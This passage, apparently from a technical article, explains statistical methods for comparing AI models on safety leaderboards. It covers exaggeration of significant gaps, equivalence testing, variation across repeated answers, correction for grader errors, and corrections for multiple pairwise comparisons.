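In the exact test on 200 prompts, the smallest gap that can be significant is 3 points, which occurs when the models differ on 6 prompts, all in favor of the same model. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant result therefore overstates it by at least half. On average, the significant gaps would be about 4 points, twice the true gap. Card and colleagues found almost the same exaggeration, 1.9 times, for a 2-point gap on 500 questions when the models agree on 90% of them. With 2,000 questions, the exaggeration fell to 1.1 times.

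*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways a statistically significant result can be wrong. A *Type M* (magnitude) error exaggerates the size of the effect, and a *Type S* (sign) error gets its direction wrong. The paper found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%. At 13% power, significant results exaggerate the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020).

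Power can easily be that low on a leaderboard where the best models are close together. If the true gap between two models were half a point and its standard error 1.4 points, as for A and B, the power would be about 6%. Roughly one significant result in six would put the less safe model ahead, and the average significant gap would be almost seven times the true one.

The distortion comes from selecting only the significant results. An operator can avoid it by publishing every difference with its interval, though it returns if readers quote only the striking ones. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these error rates are not useful for designing or interpreting studies, and that analysts should test against a minimum effect instead of zero. Doing so doesn't remove the exaggeration, but it is a good suggestion for leaderboards. Two different AI models almost certainly have slightly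 different failure rates, so it is more useful to test whether the difference is large enough to matter.

### When two models count as equally safe

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues, for example, could attribute accuracy losses of as little as 0.3% to real degradation. A non-significant result also does not show that two models are equally safe, because a test with 200 prompts has little statistical power.

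*Equivalence testing* deals with both problems. The analyst first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The standard method then uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that B is worse than A by at least the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that A is worse than B by at least the margin. If the analyst can reject both hypotheses at the 0.05 level, the models count as equivalent. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains this method for psychologists. It is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% on one side.

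The 90% interval for the difference between A and B is −0.3 to 4.3 points. With a margin of 1 point, the test shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence, so it is inconclusive. With a margin of 5 points, the models would pass as equally safe, although B's observed failure rate is two-thirds higher than A's. The operator therefore has to base the margin on the practical consequences of a difference, and set it before seeing the results. A margin of 1 point means treating up to 10,000 extra failures per million harmful requests as negligible.

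For very safe models, a margin in points may not make sense, since failure rates of 0.1% and 0.9% could count as equivalent under a 1-point margin. A ratio would work better. Drug regulators already use one. Tomek and colleagues note that two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them falls between 0.80 and 1.25.

Showing equivalence usually takes more prompts than showing a difference. If A and B were equally safe and disagreed on 4% of prompts, showing equivalence to within 1 point with 80% power would take about 3,400 prompts, and to within half a point about 13,700. The sample sizes in Singh's published tables are too small. The formula behind them doesn't account for the need to pass both one-sided tests, so they give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. For the two compressed models and a 2-point margin, the formula gives 2,730 problems,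 but about 3,800 are needed.

Developers rarely do any of this. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Two models with the same failure rate on a safety test could likewise fail on different requests, one on fraud and the other on cyberattacks. A developer choosing between them for a banking app would want to know which model fails on which requests.

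## Variation between repeated answers and errors by graders

The calculations so far used one answer per prompt and assumed that the grader marked it correctly. If Model B answered the same 200 prompts again, it might fail on 8 or 12 of them instead of 10, and some of its 10 recorded failures may be safe answers that the grader misread. Variation between answers is a fairly mild problem, because collecting more answers reduces it and the usual standard error already includes it. Grading errors are worse, because a grader that errs more often on one model than on another can put the two in the wrong order, and adding prompts doesn't correct this.

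### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software running the model usually draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls the draw. At 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, at lower settings it favours the most likely tokens more, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The *random seed* is the number that starts the software's random number generator, so changing the seed changes the draws.

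Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness. Graphics chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the other requests a server is handling. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran harmful prompts five times each at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%.

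### Variance between prompts and within them

A model fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ, which may be close to zero for a blatant request and close to a half for a borderline one. The *between-prompt variance* is the variance of pᵢ across the target population. The *within-prompt variance* is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much a single answer varies once the prompt is fixed. The two add up to p(1 − p), the variance in the square-root rule.

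If the model gives K answers to each of n prompts, averaging the K answers divides only the within-prompt part by K. Averaging over the prompts then divides everything by n:

SE² = ( between + within/K ) / n

Model B fails 5% of the time, so its total variance is 0.0475. Suppose that 0.02 of this is between prompts and 0.0275 is within them. That would happen if B failed 45% of the time on one prompt in nine and never on the others.

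| Prompts | Answers to each | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| 200 | no limit | no limit | 1.0 point |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.5 points |

Collecting ten answers to each prompt instead of one reduces the standard error by less than a third, and no number of answers per prompt reduces it below 1 point. Doubling the number of prompts reduces the error about as much as ten answers do, with a fifth of the grading.

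How much repeated answers help depends on how much of the variance is between prompts and how much is within them. If B had the same 5% chance of failing on every prompt, the between-prompt variance would be zero, and collecting ten answers to each prompt would reduce the standard error as much as using ten times as many prompts. Repeated answers would not reduce it at all if B always failed on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. For a claim about only these 200 prompts, between-prompt variance doesn't count, so ten answers to each would cut the standard error from 1.2 points to 0.4.

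The best K also depends on cost, because writing a good new prompt takes an expert's time, while generating another answer takes a few seconds of computing. For a fixed budget, the best K is the square root of [(within/between) × (cost of a prompt/cost of a graded answer)]. If a new prompt costs as much as 20 graded answers, the best K in the example is about five answers per prompt.

Answers to the same prompt form a cluster, so the operator should average the answers to each of the 200 prompts and calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 1.1.

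Repeated answers can help much more in a paired comparison. Two models' answers to one prompt vary independently, so the covariance of 0.0185 between the scores of A and B comes entirely from the prompts, and pairing removes the variance caused by this shared difficulty. Most of the remaining variance is within prompts, where repetition reduces it. If A's variance splits into 0.018 between prompts and 0.0111 within them, five answers per prompt reduce the standard error of the difference from 1.4 points to 0.7. That is enough for 80% power against a true gap of 2 points, which would take about 780 prompts with one answer each. The gain is this large because almost exactly the same prompts are difficult for both invented models. If the models had different weaknesses, more of the variance would lie between prompts, and only new prompts would reduce it.

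### How often refusals flip

Larsen tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. That gave 20 answers per prompt from each model, or 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counts as flipped if its answers didn't all get the same label.

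| Model | 5 runs at temperature 0 | 5 runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The average flip rate over all 20 runs was 24.9%. Many of the flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. With only two labels, the average fell to 17.8% if partial answers counted as unsafe and to 11.4% if they counted as safe.

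Two flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. A prompt with a 5% chance of failure has a 23% chance of showing at least one flip in 5 runs and a 64% chance in 20. Flip rates also depend on the mix of prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label), but none of the 15 about self-harm were, so a benchmark with fewer copyright requests would look steadier.

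Some of the flips came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers on 643 prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 154. The grader gave mixed labels to the identical answers on 1 of the Llama prompts and 9 of the Qwen prompts. It ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed.

Larsen also compared a single run with the majority label from many runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two agreed on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable and recommends at least three answers per prompt. That is good advice for finding out whether a model will refuse a particular request. It matters less for a leaderboard, because chance failures on some prompts may be offset by chance refusals on others, and the average over prompts isn't biased in either direction.

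All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest current models may be steadier or less steady.

### One attempt or any of several

With several answers per prompt, an operator can report two different failure rates. One is the average over all answers. The other is the share of prompts on which at least one of K answers was unsafe. If a prompt has a chance pᵢ of failure on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one failure in K attempts is:

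1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ

Models can rank differently on the two rates. Suppose Model C has a 2% chance of failing on every prompt, while Model D always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the others. C's average failure rate is lower, at 2% against 5%. But in ten attempts per prompt, C fails at least once on 18% of prompts, while D still fails on only 5%. Both rankings are correct, but the average matters more for ordinary users, who ask once, and the any-of-ten rate matters more for an attacker who can keep asking.

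In Larsen's results, as on Arena's December board, failures were concentrated on some of the prompts. About 6% of all answers complied fully. If these had been spread evenly, about 70% of model-prompt pairs would have had at least one among their 20 answers, but only 13% did.

For the same reason, a one-attempt rate is not comparable with an any-of-K rate, nor are two any-of-K rates with different K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They found a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 answers succeeded, while the second was based on one answer per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least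 once in 392 answers.

In their own experiment on two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 answers to each of 100 prompts at each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of failure on many prompts, but on many others they raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero, which made at least one failure in 49 attempts noticeably more likely.

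No formula can turn a model's average failure rate into an any-of-K rate, because the any-of-K rate also depends on how pᵢ varies between prompts. But an operator who has kept the results for each prompt can compute the rate for any smaller number of attempts. If f of a prompt's K answers were unsafe, the chance that a random k of them include at least one unsafe answer is 1 − C(K − f, k)/C(K, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a prompt with one failure in ten answers, the any-of-five rate is 50%. By averaging this rate over the prompts, a board with ten runs per prompt can compare its results fairly with those of a board that used five.

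Any-of-K rates also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, a model that never fails will appear to fail at least once in ten attempts on nearly 10% of prompts.

### When the grader reverses the order

Two numbers describe a grader that labels answers as safe or unsafe. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe answers that it flags. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of safe answers that it flags, and one minus this is its *specificity*. If p is the true failure rate, the expected observed rate is:

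observed = sensitivity × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)

Suppose the true failure rates are 3% for model A and 5% for model B, and the grader detects 90% of each model's failures. It also wrongly flags 4% of A's safe answers and 1% of B's, perhaps because A explains its refusals at length. A's observed failure rate is then 0.9 × 3% + 4% × 97%, or about 6.6%, and B's is 0.9 × 5% + 1% × 95%, or about 5.5%, so A ranks below B even though it is safer.

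Missed failures lower A's measured failure rate by only 0.3 points, while false alarms raise it by 3.9, because safe answers outnumber unsafe ones by more than 30 to 1. For very safe models, a false alarm rate of a few percent can exceed the true failure rate.

A larger test makes the wrong ranking more likely. If the two scores are uncorrelated, B comes out ahead about 68% of the time with 200 prompts, 93% of the time with 2,000, and almost always with 10,000. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the gap typically runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 points in B's favour, so a reader who checked for significance would be confident in the wrong ranking. The standard error doesn't reflect the grader's mistakes because the grader would make the same ones on any other prompts.

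The choice of grader can shift scores by more than the gap between A and B. Larsen had both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label 35,005 answers from two of the models. The two graders agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6% as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 8.3%. A shift like that doesn't change a ranking if it affects every model equally.

### Why a grader errs more on some models

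Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail on exactly half of the prompts. The grader is right about 80% of the answers from each, but more of its errors are missed failures on the first system and false alarms on the second, so the expected observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. They also cite a team whose two graders often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

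One possible cause is that AI graders favour their own answers or those of related models. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would choose it in 68%. Google also warns in its guidance that graders may score related models higher and can miss unsafe outputs, as described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

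Researchers dispute how much of this is real self-preference. A grader that can't solve a problem will often approve wrong answers to it, including its own, which can look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) accounted for such errors across 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the apparent findings of self-preference remained significant. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that a program could check, and found little or no self-preference. Graders can also be biased against their own output, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) includes this in its definition of self-preference bias.

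For a ranking, the cause of grader errors matters less than whether the errors differ between models, which can happen simply because the models write in different styles. Soumik tested five graders in *Judging the Judges* and found that style had by far the largest effect, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Some graders preferred longer answers and one preferred shorter ones. Even the best combination of grader and correction method reached only 71% agreement.

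Most of this evidence comes from asking graders which of two answers is better. Deciding whether an answer helps with a crime is a different task, and probably easier in clear cases, so operators can't use these figures as a safety grader's error rates and have to measure those rates themselves.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

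p = ( observed − false alarm rate ) / ( sensitivity − false alarm rate )

For A this is (6.58% − 4%)/0.86, or 3%, and for B it is (5.45% − 1%)/0.89, or 5%, which restores the right order. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often.

In practice the operator has to estimate the grader's error rates by having people label some answers, and those estimates add uncertainty of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes it. Write o for the observed rate, s for sensitivity, f for the false alarm rate, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of unsafe and safe answers that people labelled:

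SE² = [ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the next two come from the human labels. Dividing by J² enlarges all three. With 200 prompts and perfect grading, A's standard error would be 1.2 points. With this grader it is 2.0 points even if the operator knows the error rates exactly, so the 200 prompts give about as much precision as 70 perfectly graded ones. If the operator estimates the error rates from 100 safe and 100 unsafe human-labeled answers, the standard error is 3.0 points, as large as the failure rate.

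Almost all of the extra uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. With a fixed number of labels, the best split for A is about 21 safe answers for every unsafe one. Lee and colleagues' shortcut for choosing this ratio would give only about 9 to 1, because it uses the observed rate in place of the true one, and false alarms more than double A's observed rate.

In their simulations, the grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. The uncorrected 95% intervals hardly ever contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers, the corrected intervals for six models contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 percentage points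 wide.

Correcting an AI grader's errors requires human labels, which could instead be used to grade the test directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when AI grading plus correction is more precise than direct grading with the same number of human labels, assuming an unlimited supply of AI-graded answers. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to meet this condition. It is especially hard to meet for safe models. By their formula, if a grader correctly classifies 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe ones, using it with correction is less precise than direct human grading whenever the true failure rate is below about 6%.

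### The same correction for every model

Measuring the grader's error rates once and applying the same correction to the whole table avoids the expense of labelling answers from every model, but it cannot change the ranking. The correction subtracts the same number from every observed rate and divides by the same J, which widens the gaps but keeps the order. If the operator pooled the labels for A and B, the false alarm rate would be about 2.5%. The corrected rates would be 4.7% for A and 3.4% for B, still in the wrong order and slightly further apart than before.

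Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two AI graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, J was fairly similar for the two models. In biology, it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen with one grader, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models then gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. In simulations with a weak grader, correcting with shared error rates gave worse results than not correcting at all if the mismatch between the models was large enough.

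Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the differences with confidence intervals. An interval that excludes zero rules out a shared correction, but an interval that includes zero doesn't justify a shared correction, because with few labels the interval will be wide even when the error rates differ.

An alternative called *prediction-powered inference* starts with the failure rate that people found in a sample of one model's answers. The operator subtracts the failure rate the AI grader reports on that sample from the rate it reports on all of the model's answers, then adds a share of the difference to the human figure. PPI++, a version of this method, chooses the share that gives the estimate the smallest variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. Lee and colleagues object that the method is biased if the labelled answers have a different failure rate from the rest,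 as they would if people looked only at suspicious ones. Drawing the sample at random from each model's own test answers avoids this problem.

For A and B, suppose the AI grader marks 10,000 answers from each model and people label a separate random sample of 1,000 from each. Ignoring any pairing, the expected results are:

| Method | B's rate minus A's | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI grades, uncorrected | −1.1 points | 0.3 |
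| Shared correction | −1.3 points | 0.4 |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | 2.0 points | 0.9 |
| Human labels alone | 2.0 points | 0.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 points | 0.6 |

The two methods with the smallest standard errors give the wrong order. Among the other three, PPI++ is clearly the best, and the separate corrections do no better than ignoring the AI grader. More AI-graded answers would barely improve the separate corrections, whose standard error would stay above 0.8 points until people labelled more answers.

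## False findings when every pair of models is compared

A and B are only one of the 45 pairs on the invented board of ten models. If a test gives a false alarm on 5% of equally safe pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than 5% when an analyst runs it on all 45.

### How comparisons multiply

A leaderboard with M models has M(M − 1)/2 pairs to compare. If all the models were equally safe, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would still produce a significant difference in about 5% of pairs on average. Many leaderboards also report results by type of harm, and each category adds another full set of comparisons.

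| Models | Pairs | False differences expected | Pairs in five harm categories | False differences expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 2 | 225 | 11 |
| 24 | 276 | 14 | 1,380 | 69 |
| 56 | 1,540 | 77 | 7,700 | 385 |

The first HELM Safety board had 24 models and five benchmarks, as in the middle row. Adding a second metric, such as an any-of-ten failure rate next to the one-attempt rate, would double the numbers again.

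These averages don't depend on how the tests are related, but the chance of at least one false difference does. For 45 independent tests, it would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. Pairs on a leaderboard are related because one lucky score makes a model look safer than several others. False differences are therefore concentrated on fewer leaderboards, and more leaderboards have none. For ten equally safe models with equally precise scores, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of runs, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

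A correction for multiple comparisons should count every pair of models compared, including pairs that nobody reports. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, ranked nine models and highlighted the eight gaps between neighbours, but corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps were not significant after the correction. The same correction is needed when a reader picks out one striking gap, because the reader has in effect compared every pair to find it.

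### Two error rates

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that a set of tests yields at least one false finding. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of findings that are false, where the share counts as zero when there are no findings. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced this rate because they thought a few errors in a long list of findings often do little harm.

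The family-wise error rate can be much higher than the false discovery rate. If every release of a leaderboard listed 40 differences and two were false, the family-wise error rate would be 100% and the false discovery rate 5%. The two rates are equal when all the models are equally safe, because every finding is then false. Otherwise the false discovery rate is equal or lower, so any method that keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% also keeps the false discovery rate below 5%.

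### Four procedures on one list

Suppose five of the 45 tests give p-values of 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.003, 0.0042 and 0.012, and the other forty give values above 0.05. Without a correction, those five differences are significant.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, 0.00111. Only 0.0004 is below it.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this by testing the p-values in order from the smallest up. The smallest is compared with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, then 0.05/43, and testing stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.0004 passes but 0.0015 is above its threshold of 0.00114, so Holm's method also finds one significant difference. It can never find fewer than Bonferroni. In Holm's example of ten tests, four of them on very large effects, the chance of detecting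 both of two moderate effects rose from 44% with Bonferroni to 57% with his method.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure also sorts the p-values, but gives the one in place i a cutoff of 0.05 × i/45. The analyst finds the last p-value that is at or below its cutoff, and declares that difference and all those before it significant. The fourth p-value, 0.0042, is below its cutoff of 0.00444. The fifth, 0.012, is above 0.00556, and no later one passes, so the analyst declares four differences significant. An earlier p-value can miss its own cutoff and still count. If the third had been 0.004 instead of 0.003, it would have missed its cutoff of 0.00333, but its difference would still have been declared significant because the fourth passes.

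*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives a stricter version that divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/45, or 4.39. The first cutoff drops to 0.00025, which is below the smallest p-value, 0.0004. No later p-value meets its cutoff either, so this version finds no significant difference between any pair of models.

| Place | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff |
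|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00111 | 0.00111 | 0.00111 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.00111 | 0.00114 | 0.00222 | 0.00051 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.00111 | 0.00116 | 0.00333 | 0.00076 |
| 4 | 0.0042 | 0.00111 | 0.00119 | 0.00444 | 0.00101 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.00111 | 0.00122 | 0.00556 | 0.00126 |
| Differences certified | | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

On the list above, Benjamini–Yekutieli finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni offers a stronger guarantee. Neither method is better on every list, and Benjamini–Yekutieli does badly when there are only a few differences to find. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved version that never finds fewer differences than the original. On a set of 34 comparisons, it found eight instead of six, but it still finds none on the list above.

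### When the tests share models and prompts

The Bonferroni correction works however the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If each of 45 tests has a 0.05/45 probability of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most 0.05.

Holm's method is equally general. Suppose that 30 of the 45 pairs are truly equal. The chance that any of those 30 has a p-value of 0.05/30 or less is at most 5%. If none does, the procedure makes no false findings. It tests at most 15 pairs before reaching a truly equal one, so the cutoff for that pair is at most 0.05/30. The pair's p-value is above the cutoff, and the procedure stops there.

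This generality wastes some information. If A and B are equally safe and so are B and C, then A and C must be too, so some combinations of true and false among the 45 statements of equality are impossible. If one pair of ten models differs, at most 36 of the other 44 pairs can be equal. Shaffer's 1986 refinement therefore uses 0.05/36, or 0.00139, as the second cutoff, and 0.0015 is slightly above it. Tukey's test uses the exact distribution of the gap between the best and worst of ten equally good models. Its cutoff is about 0.0016, so a second difference would be significant. But as Mandujano Reyes notes, Tukey's guarantee is exact only for balanced designs with independent, identically distributed errors, and the variance of a failure rate changes with the rate.

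The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is harder to justify. The 1995 proof covers independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a kind of positive dependence, where a high result on one test never makes high results on the others less likely. One-sided comparisons of several models with a single reference model can meet this condition, but comparisons of all pairs don't. If model B scores well by luck, its lead over C grows while A's lead over B shrinks. Benjamini and Yekutieli left open whether the procedure works for all pairs, although simulations had found that it did. Without any assumption about dependence, the false discovery rate for 45 tests could reach 5% × 4.39, or 22%, but only under a joint distribution that they call "quite bizarre".

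*A more practical approach for the Benjamini-Hochberg FDR controlling procedure* (2015) recommends the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version for pairwise comparisons. Liu, Leung and Shao later proved in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for all pairs as the numbers of models and observations grow, provided that at least one difference is large. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) points out that positive dependence is sufficient for this control but not necessary.

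The 2017 proof assumes a separate sample for each model, but leaderboards usually give every model the same prompts. This probably matters little, because subtracting one model's score from another's on the same prompt removes the difficulty that the prompt poses for all models, and the remaining differences behave as if the samples were separate. The cancellation is only approximate in practice since, for example, two models from one developer may share a weakness that the others lack. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore seems reasonable for a large board, but Holm is the better choice for an operator who needs a guarantee.

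### What a correction costs

A stricter cutoff requires more prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.11. By the same formula, the factor is 2.14 for a board of ten models (45 pairs) and 3.18 for a board of 56 (1,540 pairs). The 780 prompts needed to distinguish A from B would grow to about 1,700 on the smaller board and 2,500 on the larger one. The larger board needs only about 50% more prompts than the smaller one, although it has 34 times as many pairs.

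The effect is more severe on a small test. Without a correction, the exact McNemar test needs at least 6 disagreements, all in the same direction, to find a significant difference. With the Bonferroni cutoff for 45 pairs it needs at least 11, and for 1,540 pairs at least 16, which is a gap of 8 percentage points on 200 prompts. If the safest models on a board all fail on less than 5% of the prompts, a 200-prompt test can't establish any difference among them with either correction.

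Confidence intervals also widen, because each has to extend 3.26 standard errors to either side, instead of 1.96, for all 45 to contain the true differences at once in 95% of samples. The interval for B's failure rate minus A's then runs from −2.6 to 6.6 points, compared with −0.8 to 4.8 without the correction. Holm's step-by-step method can't narrow these intervals. For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni. The Šidák cutoff for 45 tests is 1 − 0.95^(1/45), or 0.00114.

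Corrections change conclusions on real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after Bonferroni or Holm. For one of those three, a different but equally defensible analysis gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033, so its significance depended on the method.

### Which guarantee suits which claim

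False discovery control is well suited to screening. Suppose a bank wants to narrow 56 models down to ten for thorough testing. A false difference may lead it to drop a model that was as safe as the ones it kept, which is a small loss, while a Bonferroni correction could leave it with hardly any differences to act on. Benjamini and Hochberg give a similar example, screening chemicals for possible drugs. In one of their simulations, with 32 real effects of different sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and their procedure detected 65%.

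False discovery control also works well when tests are divided into harm categories. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that if the false discovery rate is below 5% in each of several families of tests, it is also below 5% overall, as long as the families are large and contain some real differences. Family-wise error rates add up, so five categories at 5% each could have a 25% chance of at least one false finding. Their example is a disputed study of low-level lead exposure in children, with 35 outcomes in three families. With a family-wise correction, they found six effects when they corrected each family separately, but only two when they corrected all 35 outcomes together. With Benjamini–Hochberg, they found nine either way.

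Naming a safest model calls for family-wise error control, because one false comparison can make the whole claim wrong. Benjamini and Yekutieli make the same point about recommending one of several treatments from a single experiment. The correction needed depends on whether the model was chosen before or after the results were seen. If a developer announces before the test that its model is safer than the nine others, it can test each of the nine comparisons at 0.05 without correction, because the claim requires all nine to be significant. If the model is chosen from the results, controlling the family-wise error rate over all 45 pairs is sufficient, though stricter than necessary.

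An accusation against one developer needs at least as much care. A false discovery rate of 5% applies to a list of findings as a whole and isn't the chance that any particular finding is false. If a leaderboard declares 40 differences, about two could be false, and all the harm from those errors falls on the developers wrongly declared worse. The accuser also usually chooses the pair after seeing the results. Xu and colleagues show that picking a subset of the findings afterwards requires a stronger, simultaneous guarantee, which the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't generally provide.

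An operator who already suspects one model can plan for this. Holm's paper includes a version that gives more important tests a larger share of the 5%. Suppose the operator had reserved half of the 5% for one pair before the test, and that pair had the p-value of 0.012. Its cutoff would be 0.025, so it would pass. The other 44 pairs would start with cutoffs of 0.00057 each, so the pair with a p-value of 0.0004 would still pass. The board would then have two certified differences, both with family-wise protection, instead of the one from the equal split.

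### Why the findings may not form a ranking

A ranking has to put neighbouring models in the right order, and the differences between neighbours are the hardest to establish. The false discovery rate is an average over all the findings, most of which compare models that are far apart, so it can be low even when many of the findings about close models are false.

Suppose somebody adds an eleventh model to the invented list, and it is far less safe than the other ten. There are now 55 pairs, and the ten new ones have p-values near zero. The p-value of 0.012 moves from fifth place to fifteenth, where its cutoff is 0.05 × 15/55, or 0.0136, so Benjamini–Hochberg now counts that pair of models as significantly different only because a much worse model was added. Holm's method avoids this problem here, because 45 pairs remain after the ten new ones are found significant, and the cutoffs for those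 45 are the same as before.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a leaderboard of nine models, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all 36 pairs. It found significant differences in 34, and the other two were pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The paper concludes that the ordering is reliable everywhere except at those two boundaries. The method doesn't support that conclusion, because a 5% false discovery rate permits about 1.7 false findings among 34 on average. Any false findings would most likely be among the three differences between neighbours that were only narrowly significant. The evidence was much stronger for models two or more ranks apart, so the broad order is probably right.

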